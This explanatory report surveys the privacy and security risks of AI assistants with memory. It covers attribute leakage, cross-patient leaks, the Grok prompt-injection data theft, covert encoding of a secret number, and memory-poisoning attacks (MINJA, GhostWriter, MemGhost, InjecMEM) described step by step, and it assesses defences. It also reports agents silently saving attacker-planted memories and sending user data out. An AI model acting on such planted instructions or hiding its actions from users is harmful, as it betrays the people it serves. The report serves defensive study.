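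In every run, the harness saved a summary of each conversation, but the assistant could read earlier summaries only in the runs with memory. After every fifth conversation, the assistant's model read the whole record and guessed all 24 attributes. Leakage here is the share it guessed correctly, with less weight on attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income.

By the end, leakage averaged 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without. The second figure is high because the record still existed in those runs, even though the assistant couldn't read it. This is similar to turning off an assistant's memory but keeping the chat history. Some attributes are also easy to guess. For example, most Americans have health insurance.

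Kaneko and colleagues attribute the difference to a loop:

1. The user mentions changing shifts at work, and the harness records this in a summary.
2. In a later conversation, the assistant gives advice that takes the shift work for granted.
3. The user goes along with this and adds a new detail.
4. The harness records the new detail, and the assistant can use it next time.

There is good evidence that users reveal more after a reply from an assistant with memory. In the first conversation, when the memory was still empty, users gave away an attribute's value in about 14% of messages both with and without memory. In later conversations, the rates were still almost equal for the user's opening message, but after the assistant had replied, they were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without.

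The researchers then edited the assistant's replies for ten conversations to remove every mention of certain attributes. If a mention affected only the user's next message, the edits should have prevented about 9 first disclosures per 1,000 attributes. They prevented 21, which suggests that each mention also leads to later mentions and disclosures.

Memory takes time to increase leakage. Users had less to explain when the assistant already knew the background. With GPT-5.6 Luna, they wrote 212 words per conversation with memory and 241 without, so the record grew more slowly at first. With Qwen3.8-27B, leakage was lower with memory for up to about the first half of the run. In a repeat with Mistral Small 4 as the user, leakage with memory exceeded leakage without it by about the 35th conversation. A short trial could therefore give the false impression that memory improves privacy.

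Refusing to discuss a subject didn't reliably protect the simulated users. In runs where they avoided stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it three times as often as those with it. After a refusal, the model guessed correctly for 41% of the uninsured users, up from 27%, but its accuracy for insured users fell from 90% to 71%. These are correlations, and they reflect what Claude Sonnet 5 considers sensitive, which may differ from what a person considers sensitive.

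A small test with people also suggested that memory helps a model guess personal attributes. Eight participants each had 30 conversations, half of them with memory on, and were told not to state any of eight attributes. By the end, the model correctly guessed three to six of the eight for each participant. For seven participants, at least one correct guess was about something they didn't remember saying. For every participant, more attributes first became guessable with memory on than with it off. Eight people are too few to show how large the effect is.

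### What memory is worth, and what filtering costs

Memory noticeably improved the assistant's replies. Claude Sonnet 5 rated them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness (how well they handled the current request) and coherence (how well they followed on from earlier conversations). The table gives average ratings for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Setting | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
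|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory; filter blocks messages that state an attribute | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Memory; filter also blocks messages that hint at one | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Memory; software anonymises the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory; software anonymises summaries before saving them | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Memory; assistant avoids mentioning attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

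The gain in helpfulness is better evidence of memory's value than the gain in coherence, because an assistant that can't read earlier conversations is bound to follow on from them badly. The ratings agreed reasonably well with those of human reviewers (a correlation of 0.67 for helpfulness).

The stricter filter reduced leakage the most, but it removed the whole benefit of memory. A real product couldn't use it, because it checked each message against the user's true attributes. The best compromise was to instruct the assistant not to state, assume or ask about the user's attributes unless the user raised them. This reduced leakage to the level without memory and kept most of the improvement in quality. The instruction slows the growth of the record but doesn't protect what is already in it.

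The memory format made some difference to leakage. In the repeat with Mistral Small 4, leakage was 62% and 66% for the two models when the assistant saw every summary, and 57% and 61% when it saw only the five most relevant to each message. Helpfulness fell by 0.3 points. A system that updated and deleted separate facts ended with leakage of 58% and 63%, so removing outdated facts helped only a little.

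Local storage is more useful here than in *InferPriv*, because leakage in this study means what someone could learn from the record. If the record and the model are both on the user's computer, no provider can read the record, lose it or hand it to a court. But the loop would still operate, and a thief or malicious program that copied the record would get a fuller profile.

### More history, more mistakes

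An assistant that deals with several people can give one person's information to another. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe an assistant in a medical practice that keeps notes on one patient's diabetes treatment. Months later, another diabetic patient asks about medication, and the assistant retrieves the first patient's notes and includes them in its reply.

An assistant's mistakes may increase over time for reasons unrelated to memory. When the researchers ran an assistant on emails sent at Enron between January 2000 and August 2001, violations rose with and without memory, because the company was nearing collapse and its emails were becoming more sensitive. They therefore froze the memory after every 200 messages and gave the assistant the same 40 test messages each time. They attributed a violation to memory only if the reply was safe without memory and they could trace the unsafe content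 to a stored note.

Violations generally increased as the history grew. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, the rate reached 30% to 50% for memory systems that searched widely through old material, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for a system that favoured recent messages. With the Enron emails, the rates were 5% to 15%. The upward trend mostly remained when the history was shuffled, so the amount of stored material seems to matter more than its order.

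Summaries can also cause problems by combining facts that were harmless separately. In one example, a memory system read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and stored this as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

These percentages don't show how often such mistakes happen in real offices. The test messages had already caused problems for at least one system in a pilot, although the same trend appeared at lower rates with randomly chosen messages. The model that judged the replies was also too strict. A human reviewer agreed with only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations it reported in a sample.

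The upward trend could be a result of the judge's errors, although Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't depend on the length of the history. In 26 of the 159 disagreements, the judge had flagged the assistant for giving people their own data, and a longer history gives the assistant more of that data to find.

Their tests of OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, avoid this difficulty because they don't use a judge, which could make mistakes. The researchers put unique fake passwords in the agent's files and searched for them in its replies, saved files and tool calls. They gave the agent 20 software tasks with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless history in its memory. All seven combinations of model and agent exposed the passwords more often as the history grew longer. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, though these are small numbers, two and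 six tasks out of 20.

OpenClaw stores its memory in files on the user's machine, so local storage didn't prevent these leaks. Checking the retrieved notes before the model writes its reply may work better. A monitor that did this caught 97.0% of the violations in the medical practice and 98.4% in the university office, but roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. So many false alarms could be acceptable if the assistant responds to a warning by answering without its memory, since the user would lose only some convenience.

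### Extracting memories on purpose

An attacker may also try to extract the memory directly by sending messages that make the assistant repeat its notes. Kaneko and colleagues cite *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) as an example of a memory-extraction attack, and such attacks often succeeded in the OpenClaw tests. Storing the memory locally doesn't stop them, because the attacker gets the notes through the assistant.

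A model that refuses to reveal a secret may still leak it. Fairoze and colleagues placed a nine-digit US Social Security number in the context of a realistic personal agent. Neither Claude Opus 4.6 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the number when asked for it. The researchers then trained an attacking model to write injections that made the agent encode the digits in some feature of an innocent-looking reply. The attack recovered the whole number in about 74% of trials with Claude and 41% with Gemini.

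Telling a model to protect a secret number can make the number easier to discover. In a separate experiment without injections, models tended to avoid the secret's digits when answering unrelated requests, and a trained decoder could use this avoidance to work out the secret. For a four-digit number, the decoder recovered all the digits from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of cases. In another comparison with the same model, it identified 5.4% of individual digits when the instruction to keep the secret was one short line and 64.3% when it was a long policy, compared with 10% for guessing. The attack is difficult because the attacker has to know the secret's length and collect many replies. The safest course is to keep such numbers out of the context window, as OpenClaw can now do with passwords and keys.

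### The Grok case

Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on xAI's chatbot, Grok. The user asks Grok to summarise a web page that contains encrypted instructions, which safety filters cannot read. Grok decrypts the instructions, follows them and sends the user's data to the attacker's server. In the demonstration, Grok did not warn the user or ask for approval.

The attack Adversa AI describes took data only from the current conversation, not memories from earlier ones, although Adversa AI's headline refers to stolen chat histories. It took everything the user had typed in that conversation, along with the user's name, approximate location and subscription level. A single conversation can still be very private, and in the demonstration the user had been discussing health.

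Adversa AI, which sells protection against such attacks, reported the problem to xAI on 3 June 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and didn't answer two more messages in August. The attack still worked on 19 August. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, declined to comment, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Grok може злити хакерам ваші чати* (2026).

Storing chats locally would not have stopped this attack, because the stolen text was already in the context window. An offline local model would have been safe from it, but a local model with web access could fail in the same way as Grok, although it might have no account details to leak. The attackers' choice of model mattered less than what its tools could reach. RBC-Ukraine reports that the same method could not steal data from Google's Gemini, because Gemini's code-running tool has no direct access to outside websites.

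## Can an outsider plant false memories?

An outsider can plant a false memory in some assistants by sending an email. The harness may copy the false statement into the context window weeks later, and the model may then act on it as if it came from the user. In recent tests, this worked in about half to nearly 90% of attempts, but the rate depends on what the attacker can access and what else is in the memory.

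TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom names ABC Travel Support as the official provider for emergency bookings, and the assistant saves this as a fact. A month later an airline cancels the user's flight, and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support.

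### The four steps of an attack

Memory poisoning works only if every step in a chain succeeds:

1. The assistant reads the attacker's text, for example in an email, a web page or a calendar invitation.
2. The harness writes some version of it to memory. If it saves only a summary, the false part may disappear.
3. In a later conversation, the harness retrieves that memory because it resembles the user's request. According to *The Price of Safety* (2026), this search ranks memories by similarity and never checks whether they deserve trust.
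4. The model acts on the memory.

For text that the assistant has read, the overall success rate is a product:

overall rate = share stored × share of those retrieved × share of those acted on

If an assistant stores 98% of planted statements and 60% of the stored ones later take effect, the attack succeeds about 59% of the time (0.98 × 0.60 = 0.588). If the 60% is instead a share of all attempts, it is already the overall success rate, and multiplying it by 98% counts the failures to store twice.

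A low overall rate can also hide a problem. If an assistant stored 98% of planted statements and acted on a tenth of those, its overall rate would be only about 10%, but nearly all the false statements would still be in its memory. The assistant could then act on them after a switch to a new model or in response to a differently worded request.

### Attacks through a shared memory

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates an attack, MINJA, that plants false records using only ordinary queries. The attack assumes that many people, such as hospital staff, share one agent and its memory, and that the attacker is one of them.

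The attacker asks about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's records are now under patient B. The agent reasons from this claim, looks up patient B, and saves the query with its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the query with shorter and shorter notes. The last saved records look like normal questions about patient A but still contain the reasoning that leads to patient B. When a colleague asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these records as examples and may look up patient B instead.

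MINJA planted its records in 98.2% of attempts, and 76.8% of the victims' later queries produced the result the attacker wanted. The agents used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which have since been superseded. The 76.8% covers all the victims' test queries, whether or not every record had been stored, so it shouldn't be multiplied by the 98.2%. The attacker prepared 10 or 15 different queries for each target, so the 76.8% is also not the success rate of a single message.

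MINJA poses little threat to an assistant that keeps a separate memory for each user, unless the attacker gets into the user's account. A family that shares one assistant and one memory would be more exposed.

### Attacks by email

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes GhostWriter, an attack that requires only the user's email address. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation to an assistant that processes new messages automatically. In one email, the attacker introduces an invented colleague, Mallory, who handles records, and politely asks for Mallory to be included in emails to clients. When the user later asks the assistant to send a client a proposal, the assistant copies Mallory in.

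The researchers tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the assistants stored the planted information 98% of the time, and it took effect 60% of the time.

It is unclear whether these figures give an overall rate of 59%, because the paper calls the 60% an activation rate "after retrieval" but never states exactly what it is a share of. If it is a share of retrieved memories, the overall rate also depends on retrieval, which averaged about 94% with GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. That would give an overall rate of about 55% (0.98 × 0.94 × 0.60). The average across all four models could be lower, because some combinations with the other two had much lower retrieval rates. If the 60% is a share of all attempts, the overall rate is 60%.

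The tests of OpenClaw's memory files used the owner's chat channel, so they did not show whether a stranger could do the same by email. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a skilled stranger can. Its attack, MemGhost, uses a model trained to write emails that make an agent save a false memory without telling the user. The model trains against an imitation of the victim's agent, and the attacker then sends the real agent a single email.

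An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the memory, gave no sign of this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session. With GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases when the agent checked the inbox by itself in the background, and in 75.0% when the user had asked it to check. The figures for an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 71.4% and 48.2%.

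Five simpler kinds of email attack, such as one that just asked the agent to save something silently, never succeeded against these two models. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so a spam filter might have stopped some of the attacks.

### An attack that needs the model's weights

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can get one message to the agent, directly or through a compromised tool, and has the model's weights. The message has two parts. The first is a long passage about a subject such as health, which makes the harness retrieve the message from memory whenever someone asks about that subject. The second is a short string that makes the model give a fixed answer, such as a recommendation to amputate. The attacker finds this string with a gradient-based search.

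In the paper's test of a memory system called MemoryOS, the harness retrieved the planted message for 46.5% of the relevant questions, and the model gave the attacker's answer in 76.6% of those cases, for an overall success rate of 35.6%. Ordinary planted commands never succeeded, even though the harness often retrieved them.

The planted message also became less effective as the memory filled. The harness retrieved it for 61.4% of the first questions on the subject, but for only 35.4% over the first 50. If the model's response to it stayed the same, the attack's overall success rate would have been about 47% at first and 27% over the first 50 questions.

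InjecMEM is mainly a threat to people who use open-weight models. A string made for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worked almost as well on a customised version of that model, but not at all on the 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions. When Tian and colleagues optimised it on two sizes at once, it worked on those versions 36.8% and 64.2% of the time once it was retrieved. Memory systems that rewrite conversations before saving them would probably break the string.

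| Attack | What the attacker needs | Stored | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | Access to an agent that shares its memory between users | 98.2% | 76.8% of victims' queries |
| GhostWriter | The user's address | 98% | About 55% to 60%, possibly lower |
| MemGhost, GPT-5.4 | The user's address and a similar agent to practise on | 94.6% to 96.4% | 75.0% to 87.5%, unnoticed |
| InjecMEM, MemoryOS | One message to the agent and the model's weights | Assumed | 35.6% |

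These rates can't rank the attacks, because the models, memories and definitions of success all differ.

### Do genuine memories protect the assistant?

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* that MINJA's high success rates came from idealised conditions. They repeated the attack on an agent that looks up health records, varying what was in its memory beforehand and how many records it retrieved for each query.

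| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six genuine records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Only two of the six genuine records concerned the targeted patient, but they made a large difference. They resembled the new query more closely than the planted records, which also mentioned a second patient, so they filled most of the three retrieval slots. With ten slots, the planted records were retrieved again.

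Sunil and colleagues conclude that attacking a real hospital system with millions of records would be very difficult, but six records, one pair of patients and two old models are weak evidence for that conclusion. In the original MINJA tests, having more genuine records lowered the attack success rate in some cases but not in others. As the number of unrelated queries rose from 25 to 100, the rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records, but stayed above 80% on another and above 96% for a shopping agent.

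Genuine memories protect a personal assistant best when they concern the same subject as the false one. A user who has written to an accountant for years has many records of the accountant's real address that compete with a false one, but none that compete with the claim that Mallory has joined the company. In GhostWriter, the attack usually worked even though the assistants had already processed 32 emails and calendar events from a simulated working week.

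### Have real attackers used it?

Companies have already tried to plant memories for marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links that people had received by email. The links usually belonged to "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Several prompts promoted health or financial sites.

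All 31 were real businesses, and some had used free software made for this purpose. Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many worked. It notes that the results varied between assistants and over time.

There is less evidence that criminals plant false memories. David Kasabji of the IT company Conscia says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers are not yet using the technique widely and that most examples are researchers' demonstrations. This is one expert's judgment, and a false memory that takes effect weeks later would be hard to trace to its source.

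The delay also makes testing harder. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a University of Calgary study of 2,614 simulated attacks. Some attacks, such as those that changed the agent's behaviour gradually, passed checks of individual steps and became apparent only in later interactions.

### How AM-Sentry screens memories

Filters for prompt injection often miss false memories, which can look like ordinary information. One filter tested by Torres and colleagues caught none of GhostWriter's messages. When asked to look for injections, GPT-5.4-mini caught 85% of the messages that gave orders, but only 6% of those that made polite requests or stated false facts.

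Their own defence, AM-Sentry, checks each memory before the assistant saves it and can check it again on retrieval. It has three levels of strictness for saving. At the lowest, a model simply decides whether the information is likely to be useful. At the middle level, the model scores the information's type, origin, reliability and usefulness from 0 to 1, and ordinary code then calculates:

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

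AM-Sentry rejects anything that scores 0.6 or more. An instruction has a type score of 1.0 and an untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2, so an instruction from a stranger scores 0.8 and is rejected. But contact information has a type score of only 0.1. A stranger's email with a false address for a colleague would score 0.08 and pass, if the model also rated it useful enough. A false change to a workflow would score 0.56 and pass too. This may be one reason the middle level still let through 70% to 84% of the attacks with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

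The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist that includes possible harm, the source, and any conflict with other memories. A second model then checks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. With the three hosted models, this level let through an average of 15% of the planted memories. When the researchers added the check on retrieval, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded from start to finish.

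The strictest level worked badly with Llama 3.1 8B, the only model that ran locally, letting through 77% of the planted memories, although the check on retrieval cut the overall attack success rate to 20%. Llama 3.1 is old, and a current small model might do better, but a home user can't assume that a defence tested on hosted models will work as well on a local one.

AM-Sentry had only a small effect on ordinary work in the system the paper examines most closely. With the stricter settings, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. The score fell more in some other systems, especially with Llama. AM-Sentry also needs extra model calls, which take time on home hardware.

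Nobody has yet tested AM-Sentry against attackers who know how it works. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) ran such a test on a similar defence, SENTINEL, using an automated attack that reworded false memories to avoid the warning signs SENTINEL checks for. SENTINEL gave no protection with any of the models tested.

*MemPoison* (2026) also suggests that screening leaves substantial risk. Poisoned memories corrupted 55% to 67% of answers from ten undefended agents. A defence that cleans the memory reduced the rate to 27%, but it was still 37% for the hardest attacks.

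### Sources, expiry and confirmation

Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with a record of where it came from and whether the user has confirmed it. The record can help investigate a suspicious memory, but it doesn't automatically prevent an attack. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) used such records to rank memories from untrusted sources lower, and the result was statistically indistinguishable from no defence (p = 0.80). The paper suggests reserving some places for trusted memories instead, but does not implement this.

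Letting a model decide how far to trust a memory is riskier, because the attacker can write text that sounds trustworthy. Sunil and colleagues tried this with two models. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 memories it assessed, which would leave the assistant with no memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 82 memories a perfect score, and 54 of them were malicious.

Expiry limits how long a false memory can last, but it also removes genuine ones. Dong and colleagues also point out that an attacker can act just before the victim uses the agent. In the health-record study, trust in a memory was supposed to decline with age, but all 54 malicious memories would still have passed the check on retrieval. Kasabji recommends review and expiry only for memories that nobody has verified, which would spare most of the facts a user cares about.

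A contradiction check holds back a new memory that conflicts with an old one until the user confirms it. It would probably catch a false new address for the user's accountant but not Mallory, and it would interrupt the user whenever someone really moved house or changed a deadline.

Asking the user to confirm every change is safer but tedious, and in the OpenClaw tests it also held up most legitimate changes. Having the agent report what it has done is less tedious. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the user's request asking the agent what it had checked and done. Unnoticed attacks on OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4 and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Sonnet 4.6.

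The report doesn't stop the agent from saving the memory. GPT-5.4 saved it in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2%. The user has to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the entry. Kasabji recommends requiring a person's approval for payments and other actions that the user can't undo, so that one false memory cannot cause them by itself.

### A local file or a provider's store?

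*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) claims that its memory system completely removes the risk of attacks through the cloud because it runs on the user's machine. Local storage does prevent attackers from changing the memory on a provider's servers, but it doesn't stop MemGhost, because the assistant reads the email and writes the false entry itself. The attack worked 87.5% of the time on OpenClaw's local text files, and 85.7% of the time when the researchers replaced those files with a database called Mem0.

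| | Local text file | Provider-held store |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | The owner has to set up the checks, and a small model may apply them badly | The provider can add checks for all users, who usually can't inspect them |
| Detection | The owner can read every entry and compare the file with an older copy | The user can usually read saved memories in the settings |
| Clean-up | The owner can delete entries, search for copies or restore a backup | The user can delete entries or turn memory off, but depends on the provider to remove other copies |

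Providers of hosted assistants have an advantage in prevention because they can respond to a new attack centrally. Microsoft reports that some previously reported attacks on its assistant, Copilot, no longer worked. But hosted assistants with public web addresses are easy targets for links that fill in a prompt. A local program that doesn't accept such links avoids that attack.

A local text file is the easiest kind of memory to inspect, but its owner has to open it. Zhang and colleagues assume that users rarely do, since people talk to these agents through chat apps and the files may be on another machine. A provider's settings page may be easier to find. An owner with some technical skill can set up a separate program to report every change to a local file, which is more reliable than remembering to check it.

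Cleaning up a local memory is also easier in principle, because the owner can search all the agent's files for Mallory's name. Restoring a backup is harder because the owner has to know when the false entry first appeared, though a recorded date and source help. The owner also has to delete the original email, or the assistant may read it again and save the same false memory.

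## Why can no single score rank the options?

No single score can rank the deployment options for everyone, because it has to combine qualities that people value differently. An assistant may do ordinary work well and still be easy to hijack. Most published scores also measure the model alone, so they leave out how much hostile text the assistant will read, whether it can send data out, and who receives the user's prompts.

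### Reliable is not the same as secure

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes reliability (doing the required job without failure under stated conditions) from security (protection against threats such as attackers). An assistant that sometimes gets the date of a meeting wrong is unreliable, but a stranger may have no way to exploit that. Another assistant might summarise mail perfectly for a year and then follow instructions in a malicious message to forward the whole inbox.

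Attackers look for faults that users run into only by chance. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Ordinary users can ignore such a fault, but an attacker who works out what triggers it can cause the failure immediately.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks, five times each. They also had to cope with reworded requests, changed data formats and simulated faults in their tools. Rabanser and colleagues grouped their twelve measurements into four dimensions:

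| Dimension | What it measures | Example for an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, with similar steps and costs | It drafts the same replies on Monday and Tuesday |
| Robustness | Whether it copes with faults, new formats and rewording | It tries again when the mail server doesn't respond |
| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its success | It warns the user about the draft it got wrong |
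| Safety | How often it breaks a rule, and how seriously | It never sends a draft without permission |

The overall score is an average of the first three:

reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) ÷ 3

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of this average, because a good overall figure could conceal an assistant that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They calculate it separately:

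safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a serious one. Even this score loses information, because an assistant that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25), the same as one that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks (1 − 0.01 × 1). Rabanser and colleagues also publish the violation rate and severity separately, so readers can tell such assistants apart.

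A reliable assistant isn't necessarily useful. The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 if half the runs succeed and 1 if they all succeed or all fail, because the formula is designed to separate consistency from ability. In the tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, while robustness and safety generally improved with size. Someone choosing between a small local model and a large hosted one could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the framework's measures they used.

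None of these tests involved an attacker. "Robustness" here means coping with accidents, so a high score is not evidence that an assistant can resist prompt injection.

### Resistance depends on the attack

A model can resist one kind of prompt injection much better than another. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers two models that ChatGPT began using in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol scored 99.99% for resisting direct injections and 97.13% for indirect ones. The table converts such scores into failure rates, using Luna's scores from 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's scores from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

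| Model | Failures, direct injection | Failures, indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

GPT-6 Sol failed hundreds of times more often on indirect injections than on direct ones. Its two scores average 98.56%, a figure that would mislead almost anyone. The owner of an email assistant needs the indirect score, while a shop whose public chatbot reads only customers' questions needs the direct one.

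The ranking of Sol and the cheaper Luna also changed between generations. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol on indirect injections, but TechRepublic reports a failure rate of 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Results also depend on the attacker. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections that work. On scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). Human testers succeeded in 13% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. Testing with humans alone would have made GPT-5.1 look much safer.

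OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to them. Its low failure rate against GPT-Red is weaker evidence of how well it resists attackers who use different methods. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts had a 20.0% chance of success against GPT-5.6 Sol in a test by Gray Swan.

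Two tests can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders. In Gray Swan's test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts at a rate of 2.0% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 5.9% against Claude Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's own browser test, without extra safeguards, the rates were 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that when Anthropic turned on the safeguards in its products, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. That result depends on the safeguards as well as the model, so it doesn't apply to someone who uses Opus 5 in other software.

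### How small rates add up

An assistant may read many malicious messages in a year. If k attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that they all fail:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% |
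| 2.87% | 25.3% | 94.6% | Almost 100% |

The middle row uses the rate for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition. The other two rows use GPT-6 Sol's failure rates. The table doesn't predict how often GPT-6 Sol's users will suffer an attack, because OpenAI tested the model with stronger injections than most people are likely to receive.

Real attempts are also not independent. The Space Lab gives Opus 5 a success rate of 0.2% for one attempt. The formula predicts 3.0% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even a single-attempt rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%.

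A likely reason is that a model tends to be strong in some situations and weak in others. In an extreme case, one malicious email in 200 might work every time and the other 199 never. The average success rate would be 0.5%, but an attacker who picked one of these emails at random and sent it 100 times would have a 0.5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 39% if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance.

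An attacker who learns between attempts can do better than the formula predicts. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulation of its office's AI-run vending machine before attacking the real one. Help Net Security reports that GPT-Red then achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an item's price to $0.50.

The strongest evidence against pessimism about prompt injection is a test that Willison describes, in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret by email from an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, and all failed. At a success rate of 0.5%, about 30 should have worked. If the attempts were independent, the true rate is below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. But even a rate of 0.05% would give a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. Willison still advises against using such assistants where an injection could do irreversible damage. According to Fortune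 (2025), OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

Even for a very resistant model, then, the yearly risk depends on how many attacks reach it.

### Different weights, different winners

Suppose that testers had measured every quality perfectly. They would still have to decide how much each should count. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, scored 121 models from 0 to 100 on nine qualities, including privacy, factual accuracy, secure code and resistance to jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its safety rules). An overall score is a weighted average:

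overall score = sum of (weight × score for each quality)

Deniz and colleagues chose six weighting profiles to represent different users. The healthcare profile, for example, gives more weight to accuracy, privacy and safety, while the coding-assistant profile gives more weight to secure code and resistance to attack. The table shows which of the 15 models with the highest equal-weight scores came first under each profile, and where three others ranked.

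| Profile | First place | GPT-4o | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | GPT-5 mini | 7th | 3rd | 9th |
| Healthcare | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3rd | 5th | 15th |
| Coding assistant | GPT-5 mini | 14th | 7th | 5th |
| Customer chatbot | Gemini 3 Flash | 5th | 3rd | 11th |
| Content moderation | GPT-5 mini | 12th | 5th | 6th |
| Research | GPT-4o | 1st | 4th | 15th |

Four different models ranked first across the six profiles. When Deniz and colleagues compared the models in pairs, changing the profile reversed their order 27% of the time. Some wins were narrow, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's 81.6 to 81.2 win over GPT-5 mini in healthcare.

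The effect of the weights is easiest to see with two models and two qualities. GPT-4o scored 91.1 for privacy and 51.4 for resisting jailbreaks, while Qwen3.5 27B scored 48.4 and 99.5. If privacy has weight w and jailbreak resistance has the rest, the models tie when

91.1w + 51.4(1 − w) = 48.4w + 99.5(1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 0.53. Anyone who gives privacy more than 53% of the weight should prefer GPT-4o on these scores, and anyone who gives it less should prefer Qwen. Neither choice is a mistake. (If one model were better on both qualities, it would win with any weights.)

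These rankings are a poor guide to choosing a personal assistant. The privacy tests mostly check whether a model repeats personal details from its training data or can identify which information is sensitive. None of the nine qualities covers what happens when an agent with access to tools reads an email containing hidden instructions.

### What a model's score leaves out

Changing the weights can't correct a score that lacks information about exposure. The table uses made-up numbers to show the arithmetic for a hypothetical choice between three assistants. Option A is a small local model that works offline, Option B is the same model with web access, and Option C is a large hosted model with web access.

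| | A: small, offline | B: small, with web | C: large, hosted, with web |
|---|---|---|---|
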